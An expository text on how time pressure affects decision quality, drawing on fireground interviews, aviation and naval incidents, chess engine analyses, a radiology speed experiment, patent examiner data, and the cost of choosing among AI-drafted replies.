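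The way a study counts late answers can also make its results hard to interpret. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, people decided whether to keep pumping up a balloon that might burst. Without a reminder of possible regret, they averaged 5.7 pumps when they had three seconds for each decision and 7.9 when they had no limit. A late response ended the trial automatically, so some people may have stopped early because they were slow rather than cautious.

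Even when nobody drops out, a hurried choice may not reveal a person's natural inclination. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* includes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Under high time pressure, people answered in about 1.1 seconds and looked up an average of 1.4 pieces of information, compared with 2.2 seconds and 2.2 pieces under low pressure. People under high pressure were also less likely to see both available facts, so a selfish or generous choice could reflect what they had missed.

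The same bias could affect the shop with a ten-second limit on refunds. If it measured accuracy only on the claims that workers finished in time, the claims it left out would mostly be hard ones. A shorter limit could then seem to make workers more accurate only because it excluded more of the hard claims.

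## Field studies of experts who decide under time pressure

Most time-limit experiments gave students unfamiliar choices and supplied the options. A fire officer may have seen hundreds of house fires, has to think of the options unaided, and can lose the building by waiting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how fire officers decide. In the standard theories, people compare all their options using something like a weighted sum. Officers often make critical decisions within seconds, so the researchers doubted that they had time for this comparison.

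Their study, first presented in 1986, helped start a field called naturalistic decision making. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how 30 researchers met in 1989 to compare what they had learned from firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and other professionals. The book that followed, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), begins with eight features that distinguish natural settings from traditional laboratory tasks. For example, goals are often vague, conditions keep changing, and each action alters the situation for the next decision.

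### How researchers interview experts

Klein and his colleagues rode along on a few fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby. They interviewed officers about past incidents instead, usually for about two hours. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and went back over each decision, asking what the officer had known at that moment, what he was trying to achieve, which other options he had considered, and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

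Interviewers asked an officer what he had seen, heard and thought, rather than just why he had acted, because people often explain their own behaviour wrongly. Questions like these can also uncover knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used them with nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns. The 22 nurses had an average of 13 years' experience, according to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how.

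Interviews with nurses about particular babies produced a list of signs of infection. Kahneman and Klein report that some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. The blood tests provide an independent check on the nurses' judgment, but interviews about remembered cases can't show how often nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby.

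### The fireground study

The fireground study covered 26 officers with 12 to 37 years of experience. They described 32 incidents, nearly all fires, which the researchers divided into 156 decision points. A decision point was any moment when the officer could have done something else. The researchers classified how the officer had chosen each action.

The table separates the 22 decisions made at an oil tank fire from the other 134 because that incident was very different from the rest. The tank had ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, and the local firefighters had never seen anything like it.

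| How the officer decided | Other incidents | Made in under a minute | Pumping station | Made in under a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and what to do | 117 | 108 | 10 | 6 |
| Compared options | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Officers recognised what to do in 81% of the decisions and compared options in less than 12%. Klein and colleagues had expected officers to save time by comparing only two options, and had considered even that idea radical. The officers usually considered just one, and many did not feel that they had made a decision.

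Officers matched the situation to a particular past event in only three cases. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. In the other cases, officers' memories of similar fires had merged over the years into a general sense of what was typical.

The pumping station fire burned for about a week. Officers who were experts at other fires were almost novices at this one, and they argued over their options until they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size. They made many of these decisions in groups, which may explain some of the extra deliberation.

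Most decisions (78%) took less than a minute, but these times are rough. The researchers counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. They also recorded only how long an officer took to choose an action, not how long the officer spent working out what was happening. They later acknowledged that this earlier stage was often the most important part of the decision.

### Recognition-primed decisions

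From these interviews, Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model. An officer notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a familiar kind of situation. Recognising it gives him a goal, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action. If the officer has doubts and enough time, he imagines carrying out the action. He goes ahead if it seems to work, adjusts it if he finds a flaw, and turns to the next most typical action if he can't fix the flaw.

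In one incident, an officer answered a call about a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. He expected burning trash, and saw no smoke at the front. In the basement, he found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised a fire that was spreading upwards but could still be contained. The typical action was to attack it from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor without considering whether to evacuate the building.

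The fire then turned out to have passed the third floor, and smoke was coming from under the roof at the front, which didn't fit his assessment. He pictured the flames reaching the top of the chute and spreading along the fourth-floor hall, and concluded that the crew could no longer contain the fire without great risk to the residents. His main goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out. He called for more firefighters to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairs clear, although the stairs had hardly mattered a few minutes earlier.

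A rescue shows the later steps more clearly. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign below a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The officer first thought of the standard harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined attaching it and rejected it because turning her over would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then tried and failed to think of a simple way to adapt it. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He considered these four options one after another in less than a minute.

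The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who takes the first option that seems to work may miss a better one, even one as simple as this.

If the model is right, haste should usually harm experts less than novices. Someone who has to score every option may have no good answer when time runs out, as happened with the weighted sum in Payne and colleagues' simulation with a 50-step limit. An expert has a plausible action from the start and uses any extra time to check it. But if the expert has misread the situation, that first action will be wrong, and haste leaves no chance to notice the mistake.

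The fireground study did not test this prediction. Testing it would require giving experts and novices the same cases, randomly varying their time and scoring their answers. Klein and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, that people under time pressure will either ignore decision aids that offer options or perform worse with them, while aids that clarify the situation will help. In a trade magazine article also called *Rapid Decision Making on the Fireground*, Norris, a veteran firefighter, goes further and argues that training officers to generate and evaluate several options makes no sense. The fireground study can't support such firm advice, because it didn't measure whether officers who considered one option did better than those who considered several.

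### Objections and replies

Officers were interviewed after the incidents, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old by then. An officer might have briefly weighed two options but remembered only the one he chose. Klein and colleagues reply that people remember unusual events better than routine ones, and that officers insisted they had considered nothing else even when the interviewer suggested alternatives. Interviewers also looked first for signs of deliberate comparison. This makes it less likely that officers were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, but it doesn't show that they remembered every option they had considered.

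The researchers who proposed the theory also classified the decisions. Colleagues checked each account, but the team did not formally measure how often two people would classify the same decision the same way.

The researchers' definition of a decision point may matter even more. Officers often saw no alternative, so the researchers supplied one, sometimes an option that only a novice would consider, and counted the moment as a decision made without comparison. Officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 points, and they compared options at 16 or 18 of those (the study's text and table differ), or about six in ten. The study is good evidence that experienced officers seldom see several options, but weaker evidence that they avoid comparing the options they do see.

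The researchers studied how officers decided and didn't score the decisions for accuracy, though they found errors of judgment in some incidents. Field researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Kahneman and Klein argue that this is enough to distinguish highly competent people from mediocre ones, for example when firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Even if reputation identifies the right people, it can't show how many of their quick decisions were right, or how many more would have been right with another minute.

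The incidents were also unusually memorable or difficult. Klein and his colleagues point out that many of the decisions in them were routine, and that hard cases should involve more deliberation than ordinary ones. This is a convincing defence of their finding that comparison is rare. It doesn't support conclusions about the quality of the decisions, because the officers or their departments helped choose the incidents, and only five of the 32 counted as disappointments.

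Klein and his colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have since replicated the model among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations, and they also cite laboratory tests. Any replication that relies on interviews about past incidents would, like the original interviews, depend on memory and lack accuracy scores.

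### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had mostly studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions. There are usually some warning signs before a building collapses, and a nurse soon finds out whether a baby was ill. Predicting political events many years ahead or the price of a single stock fails the first condition, so experience in these fields can produce confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise against judging an intuition by how sure the person feels.

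Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often felt that certain hospital patients were about to develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

A person can meet the conditions for one part of a job and not for another. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. The firefighters at the pumping station had plenty of practice, but not with burning oil tanks. A refund worker who never learns which accepted claims were false may become faster over the years without getting better at spotting false claims. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms under human supervision for approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to predict.

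These conditions help identify whose quick judgments are likely to be good. Even a skilled person may benefit from a second look, though, and the conditions don't show how much better the judgments would be with more time.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a routine flight to Dubai along a designated commercial route, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

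The ship's systems had the information needed to avoid this mistake. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew misread the data and concluded that it was flying as fast as a fighter and descending towards them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The ship destroyed the plane seven minutes after first detecting it. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first saw the plane as a possible threat. The official investigation, quoted in the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, found that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

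In the recognition-primed model, the crew's mistake was to take the plane for an attacking fighter, before they chose an action. Firing was a typical response to such a fighter. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane was not joining the battle. In drift-diffusion terms, the captain seems to have started close to the threshold for treating the plane as hostile.

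It's unclear whether a few more minutes would have helped. Someone could have checked the altitude again, but a crew convinced it was under attack might have misread it a second time. A nearby American ship, the USS Sides, identified the same plane as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The crew of the Sides may have been under less stress, so comparing the two ships doesn't separate the effects of stress, expectation and lack of time. The disaster led the US Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress.

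### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and reconstructed the crew's decisions from the cockpit recordings and flight data.

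Sullenberger took the controls 12 seconds after the bird strike, and about ten seconds later he radioed that he was turning back to LaGuardia. About a minute after the strike, he told the controller that they might end up in the river. He then asked about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey before ruling that out too. He later called a return to LaGuardia "an irrevocable choice", and he told the investigators' hearing that he couldn't risk being wrong, as ABC7 New York reported. He considered the options mostly one at a time, as the model predicts, but he also weighed the danger of falling short of a runway against that of landing on water.

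To find out whether the plane could have reached a runway, the NTSB had pilots recreate the emergency in a simulator. Of the 15 usable attempts, eight ended in a successful landing at LaGuardia or Teterboro, all after an immediate turn towards the airport. But the pilots had received a full briefing, so they didn't need time to recognise the problem or decide what to do. In one attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia's runway 13 and failed to reach it.

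The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river gave the best chance of survival, but reports of these trials could easily mislead. MPR News reported in *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) that Sullenberger could have made it back safely to LaGuardia. According to the article, Airbus, which built the plane, considered a return technically feasible but thought the pilots had made the right decision.

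The single delayed attempt is weak evidence by itself, because two of the seven immediate returns to the same runway also failed. The flight data make the result more convincing. The plane sank from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds, so although waiting usually improves accuracy in laboratory tasks, here it also used up the height the plane needed to reach a runway.

The crew's speed also had drawbacks. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover. He was following a checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew never reached its instructions for landing on water. Sullenberger had started the backup power unit without waiting for the checklist, which kept the plane's stall protections working.

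During the final approach, he flew more slowly than he intended, which made the impact harder and contributed to the fuselage damage. In interviews afterwards, he said he had kept the plane at a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed it was 15 to 19 knots below the recommended minimum during the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed his difficulty partly to stress and a heavy workload. Even an expert who handled an emergency well can therefore be wrong about an important part of it. This is a problem for interview studies that have no recording to check against.

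The crew also had no practice with this exact emergency. Airline training for the loss of both engines began at 25,000 feet and always ended with at least one engine restarting. Sullenberger and his first officer could still draw on skills they had practised, including flying the plane and dividing the work. The Kahneman–Klein conditions are therefore easier to apply to particular skills than to an emergency as a whole.

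Single cases like these can show that something is possible and suggest how it happened. A crew with accurate instruments can misread them within minutes, and pilots can make a sound decision in about a minute without comparing every option in detail. But both cases are famous because of how they ended, and neither can be used to estimate how often quick decisions go wrong. A sound decision can also end badly, as the pilots' might have if the river had been full of boats. The simulator trials come closest to measuring the effect of time, because pilots could repeat the same emergency with and without a delay. However, only one attempt included the 35-second delay, so the investigators couldn't estimate how much it reduced the chance of landing safely.

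## Performance records from chess, radiology and patent examination

Chess players, radiologists and patent examiners make thousands of skilled decisions, unlike crews in a rare emergency. Researchers can check many of these decisions against an outside standard, such as a chess engine or another country's patent office. The time available also varies, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how difficult the decision is.

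### How a chess engine scores a move

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) used Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any person, to judge moves by professionals. Its estimated Elo rating was 3,544, compared with 2,856 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in their games, counting a draw as half a point.

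The engine works through possible moves and replies from a given position to a set depth, which was 24 moves in this study. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best reply. The scores are in pawns, so +1 is about as good as having one extra pawn. If the best move would leave a player at +0.8 and the move played leaves them at +0.3, the error is half a pawn.

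Researchers can average these losses, count only the large ones, or count how often a player plays the engine's first choice. The last method is simple, but it counts a harmless second-best move and the loss of a queen as equal errors.

### Do stronger players lose less in fast games?

The recognition-primed decision model predicts that time pressure hurts experts less than novices. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall tested this in 1988 by comparing the quality of stronger and weaker chess players' moves in fast and regular games. Time pressure did little harm to the stronger players' moves.

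Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving*, reached a similar conclusion from exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had little time for each move, while his opponents could think while he played the other boards. He performed only slightly below his tournament rating.

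The difference was about 100 points. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubt that this is "slight". Losing 100 points would have moved Kasparov from first to about tenth in the world, and it lowers a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 36%.

Chabris and Hearst reported in 2003 that grandmasters made significantly more errors in rapid games than in classical ones, so extra time helped even players at this level. They took the additional errors as evidence that strong players depend heavily on search, which means working out sequences of moves ahead. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the same data support theories in which pattern recognition guides a selective search.

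Van Harreveld and colleagues tested whether stronger players keep their advantage when games get faster. They analysed games played on an online chess server under different time limits, and world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time. If a 200-point rating advantage became worth only 100 points, for example, the stronger player's expected score would fall from 76% to 64%. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones, which is the opposite of what Calderwood's comparison suggests.

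The two findings may be compatible, because game results don't measure the quality of either player's moves. If both players make more random blunders in fast games, results will move towards 50–50 even if the stronger player's moves decline no more than the weaker player's.

Burns found in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. This shows that players who are good at slower games are usually good at blitz too, but not that they play equally well in both, since everyone could play much worse in blitz and still finish in the same order. The correlation is evidence for recognition only if blitz leaves almost no time to calculate, and the title of a 2016 paper, *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess, and Calculation Accuracy Increases With Expertise*, contradicts that.

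Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a large study that compared the effects of difficulty, skill and time on errors in chess. The researchers measured difficulty by the proportion of available moves that were blunders. One more blunder among five possible moves raised the error rate about as much as lowering the player's rating by 600 points. Time pressure had essentially no effect until players had less than ten seconds for a move. But players decide how to use their time and may save enough for the positions where they need it, so a time limit that someone else sets for each move could cause more errors.

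Experts can play well at speeds too fast for beginners. Findings conflict on whether hurrying harms experts' play less than that of weaker players, but no study suggests that experts would gain nothing from more time.

### Thinking time in grandmaster games

Sunde and colleagues collected 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017. All the players were rated at least 2,500, the level required for the grandmaster title, and had at least two hours each. The researchers left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often memorise. The remaining moves took 2.7 minutes on average, and 56.5% of them matched a chess engine's first choice.

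The researchers controlled for the difficulty of each position using the number of positions the engine had to examine to reach its set depth and the gap in score between the best and second-best moves. A small gap makes the best move harder to identify. They also compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game, so differences in ability between players can't explain the results.

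Slower moves were still worse after adjusting for difficulty and the time left on the clock. Each extra minute of thought was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move, and a five-minute move was about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be best than a one-minute move. Slower moves also lost slightly more value, measured in pawns, so the result doesn't depend on counting harmless second-best moves as failures.

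Sunde and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the drift-diffusion model in which people don't know beforehand how much their options differ in value. In this model, more thought improves any given decision, so the pattern doesn't mean that grandmasters should think less. People stop early when the answer becomes clear, which leaves the long decisions as mostly the ones that stayed unclear. The engine's measures of difficulty can't fully correct for this, because a position that a computer solves quickly may still baffle a person. The adjustments reduced the association only from 2.3 points per minute to 1.6.

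The clock provides a better test because it reflects the time players are allowed more than the time they take. Players get extra time at move 40, so they are usually most rushed between moves 30 and 39. They spent about 1.3 minutes less on each of these moves than on the others and found the best move 1 percentage point less often, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When the researchers compared moves of similar measured difficulty that had taken the same time, the difference grew to 4.3 points. This larger figure may exaggerate the harm because of selection. A player who is short of time and still spends three minutes on a move has probably met an unusually hard position, unlike a player who spends three minutes at leisure. The smaller figure avoids that problem but doesn't adjust for difficulty, and positions late in a game may differ from earlier ones. The true effect of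 being short of time could be either figure or neither.

### Radiologists at double speed

In a 2015 experiment, Sokolovskaya and seven colleagues controlled how fast radiologists worked. They selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, sorted them into four levels of difficulty, and measured the usual reporting speed of five experienced radiologists. Each radiologist then received a random set of 12 scans to report at normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, to report twice as fast.

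The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. A difference this large would be unlikely if speed had no effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the 120 reports are treated as independent, the data are consistent with an increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points. That range is probably too narrow, because the reports came from only five people at one hospital.

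Radiologists also seldom have to work at twice their normal speed on every case. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* mentions ways they might compensate at work, such as setting a complex scan aside until they are less tired. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of cases.

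An earlier experiment had a different result. Edwards and colleagues asked fourteen radiologists to report on ninety images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all coped with half their original time, although they said they couldn't have kept it up. They also made fewer false alarms under pressure, but that doesn't necessarily mean they read the images better, because someone who looks less carefully may report fewer things of every kind, including real disease.

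Hospital records are larger but harder to interpret. *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that radiologists who specialise in the brain and spine read an average of 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A difference like this can arise even if haste has no effect, so it is weaker evidence against heavy workloads than it looks.

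Suppose radiologists get 1% of examinations wrong however busy they are, and that half their shifts have 20 examinations and the other half have 60. At least one error would occur on 18% of the quiet shifts and 45% of the busy ones, because the busy ones contain more chances to make a mistake. Shifts with errors would then average 48.5 examinations and shifts without errors 36.0, a difference of 12.5, which is the same as in the real data.

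Shifts in which radiologists overlooked an abnormality averaged 49.5 examinations, while shifts in which they saw one but misinterpreted it averaged 43.3. If busy shifts only added more chances for error, both types of error should have increased together. Haste may make people search less thoroughly, though busy shifts could also include more of the scans in which abnormalities are easy to overlook.

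Lazic instead compared how long radiologists spent on reports with and without mistakes, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* CT reports with mistakes took 25.8 minutes and those without took 25.0. X-ray reports took 1.2 minutes with mistakes and 1.0 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays, Lazic could have missed a real effect. Harder scans could also have both taken longer and led to more mistakes, hiding any benefit of reading more slowly.

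Another weakness of comparing fast and slow radiologists is that the fast ones may be more skilled. In a review described in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many studies relied on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. The experiment with doubled speed has both limits, but it remains the most direct evidence that haste itself makes radiologists miss things.

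### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office allots its examiners a number of hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). The allowance works as a quota, not as a deadline for each application. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 had 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures were 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

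Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners and compared each one's decisions before and after promotions that reduced the time allocated to review an application. The data covered nearly 1.2 million applications with final decisions up to July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

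Patent examiners granted more patents after every promotion. At GS-14, their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than it had been at GS-7; the office's overall grant rate was 68%. With the effect of years of experience separated out, the increase was 10.3 points.

The share of rejections that were for obviousness also fell by 5 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14. These rejections take longer than other kinds because examiners usually have to find several earlier publications and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. In granted patents, the share of cited publications that came from the examiner fell by 5 percentage points before adjusting for experience and 2 after, which suggests that examiners searched less.

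To judge whether the extra patents deserved approval, the researchers looked at the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied to both offices, 44% succeeded at both. The success rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than for those they had granted at GS-7.

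A drop of 7 points in the average implies that the additional patents were much weaker than the rest. Suppose a GS-7 examiner grants 54 of every 100 applications and half of those patents would succeed at both foreign offices. At GS-14, the examiner grants 10 to 19 more, but the success rate for all the patents granted falls to 43%. Only about one to four of the additional patents would succeed abroad. This calculation assumes that inventions with applications at all three offices are typical, and they may not be.

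Frakes and Wasserman also considered what else changes when an examiner is promoted:

- The last two promotions bring less supervision, but the grant rate also rose after earlier ones that formally left supervision unchanged.
- Promotions bring higher pay, but so do the raises that examiners receive within a grade, and those did not increase the grant rate.
- Experience might make examiners more lenient, but those who stayed at GS-14 granted fewer patents over time. By their ninth year there, their grant rate was more than 5 points below its level just after promotion.

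Examiners might still get less informal supervision with each promotion. Many also pass through the lowest grades in under a year, so it's hard to separate the effects of promotion and experience at that stage. But early promotions can't explain the whole pattern, because among examiners the researchers could follow from GS-11 or below to GS-14, the grant rate rose by 9.7 percentage points between GS-11 and GS-14.

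It is less certain that the additional patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners usually decide correctly when they have enough time, and foreign offices can also make mistakes. They estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a GS-7 examiner gets would reduce the number of patents by 40,000 to 45,000 a year. On a fixed budget, examiners would also make fewer decisions and inventors would wait longer, although their rough calculation suggests that savings on lawsuits would more than cover the cost of the additional examination time.

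### Comparing the size of the effects

In all three settings, researchers can compare people with themselves when they had roughly half the time.

| | Reduction in time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists told to hurry | Half | Major misses in 27% of reports instead of 10% |
| Patent examiners, GS-7 to GS-14 | About half | 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications |
| Grandmasters, moves 30–39 | Roughly 40% | Best move 1 to 4 points less often |

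These figures measure different things. A missed tumour is an error, but some of the additional patents may be valid and a second-best chess move may do no harm. The grandmasters' performance may also have fallen less because they were free to move quickly in easy positions and save their time for hard ones. Examiners have some of that freedom because they can average their hours over many applications, while the radiologists in the experiment may have had the least.

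Only in the radiology experiment was speed assigned at random, so harder scans can't have caused both the slow reports and the errors. But its five radiologists may have been unusual, or people may behave differently in a test. The patent study includes enough examiners and real decisions to rule out both problems, and because applications are assigned at random, their difficulty is unlikely to have changed. However, a promotion changes more than the hours allowed. The chess study rules out differences between players and has the most precise scoring, but no one assigned the thinking time, so difficulty that the engine can't measure may still distort the result.

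### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The hurried patent examiners erred mainly by granting patents they should have refused. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner sets out reasons why it doesn't, so an approval requires almost no justification. To reject an application, the examiner has to search for earlier inventions, compare them with the new one and write an explanation, and the applicant may reply with arguments that take more time to answer. Even a weak, vaguely worded rejection takes longer than an approval.

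Suppose 40 of 100 applications don't deserve a patent, and the time needed to find and write up the reasons for rejecting each one is spread evenly between 5 and 25 hours. With 20 hours for each application, an examiner can reject 30 of the 40 and has to grant the other 10. With 10 hours, the examiner can reject only 10 and has to grant 30. Total grants rise from 70 to 90. The 20 additional grants are all bad patents, and the 60 deserving applications are granted either way.

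In the drift-diffusion model, a person who lowers both thresholds makes more errors of both kinds. In the patent example, the examiner's standard of proof hasn't changed, but the errors become one-sided because running out of time leads to the same outcome as finding nothing wrong. Radiologists are in a similar position, since reporting a tumour takes effort and overlooking one doesn't. The increase in major misses at double speed fits this explanation, as does the fall in false alarms in the experiment by Edwards and colleagues. Chess has no equivalent, because a player has to move either way and a bad move takes no less effort to play than a good one.

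By the same reasoning, time pressure should lead to more rejections when accepting takes more work. If the refund worker had to fill in a form to approve a claim but could refuse it with one click, a shorter time limit would probably lead to more refusals. Even if each decision took one click, rejecting a claim would take more work, because the worker has to find the earlier refund first. Rushing would then mostly lead to refunds that the shop should have refused. The shop might not notice, since customers seldom complain about refunds they shouldn't have received.

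## Experiments on choosing among several AI-proposed options

The refund worker judges one proposal at a time. A colleague who answers complaints might ask an AI system for a reply and get ten drafts, but she can send only one. A later draft may be better than the first, but she can't know that without spending time on them.

### What each extra proposal costs

How much time an extra draft adds depends on what she does with the list. The Hick–Hyman law covers only the time she needs to pick out a reply she already knows she wants. The time needed to read the drafts and check them against the order history grows in proportion to the number of drafts, and the number of pairs to compare grows even faster.

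The table assumes that picking out a known reply takes 200 milliseconds per bit, as in Hick's experiment with lamps and keys, and that reading and checking one draft takes 20 seconds.

| Drafts | Picking out a known reply | Reading and checking all drafts | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 20 s | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 40 s | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 60 s | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 100 s | 10 |
| 10 | 0.7 s | 200 s | 45 |

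Few people would make all 45 comparisons. She could instead compare each new draft only with the best so far, which takes nine comparisons, or 45 seconds at five seconds each. This works if her preferences are consistent, but drafts that differ in tone, length and accuracy may not fall into a single order. Even with this shortcut, the 0.7 seconds that the law describes is less than 0.3% of the total.

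### Why the Hick–Hyman law doesn't favour short lists

Liu and colleagues argue that, under Hick's law, people choose faster from one long list than from several short ones, because each added option increases decision time by less than the one before. Designers who cite the law in favour of short menus also use it to justify the opposite approach, dividing a long list into several short ones.

One example is a website that offers 32 cars. Choosing one of them takes 5 bits, so the Hick-Hyman law predicts a response time of a + 5b, where a is the fixed time for any response and b is the time per bit.

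| Arrangement | Predicted time | If a and b are both 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 cars on one page | a + 5b | 1.2 s |
| Four pages of eight, sorted at random | 2.5a + 7.5b | 2.0 s |
| Four categories of eight | 2a + 5b | 1.4 s |

With random pages, the visitor goes through 2.5 pages on average to find the right car, and each page takes a + 3b. With categories, the visitor chooses first among four (2 bits) and then among eight (3 bits). The total is still 5 bits, but the visitor spends the fixed time a twice.

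The predicted differences are also tiny. Liu and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen, and found that response time rose by 4 milliseconds per bit with a mouse and by 8 and 32 in two touchscreen conditions. At those rates, choosing from ten commands instead of one takes between 13 and 106 milliseconds longer. Responses in computer interfaces are usually very natural because people click directly on what they want, so Liu and colleagues suggest that designers can usually treat this part of the response time as constant.

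Organising a long list can save reading time. Suppose visitors read car names one by one, at half a second each, until they find the right one. On a single page, this takes 16.5 names on average, or about 8 seconds. With categories, it takes 2.5 category names and 4.5 car names, or 3.5 seconds. Splitting the list into random pages would save no time, because visitors would still read 16.5 names and would also have to turn pages.

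The case for dividing options into groups is stronger when people compare them in pairs. Comparing every pair among 32 cars takes 496 comparisons, but comparing every pair in a group of eight takes only 28. Finding the best car in each of four such groups and then comparing the four winners takes 118 comparisons in total. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend dividing uncategorised items when the time needed rises faster than in proportion to their number, and dividing clearly categorised items in almost every case.

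Ten drafts may not fall into clear categories. If three offer a refund, four offer a replacement and three only apologise, the worker can choose the remedy first and then read only three or four drafts. If the drafts differ only in wording, any grouping is arbitrary and she still has to read all ten.

### Suggested words and phrases

Some of the first measurements of the time and effort it takes to use suggestions came from keyboards that suggest words. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), people copied text on a mobile keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when they were likely enough to be right. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked the keyboard. But they also took longer on average, because they had to look at the suggestions, judge them and act on them.

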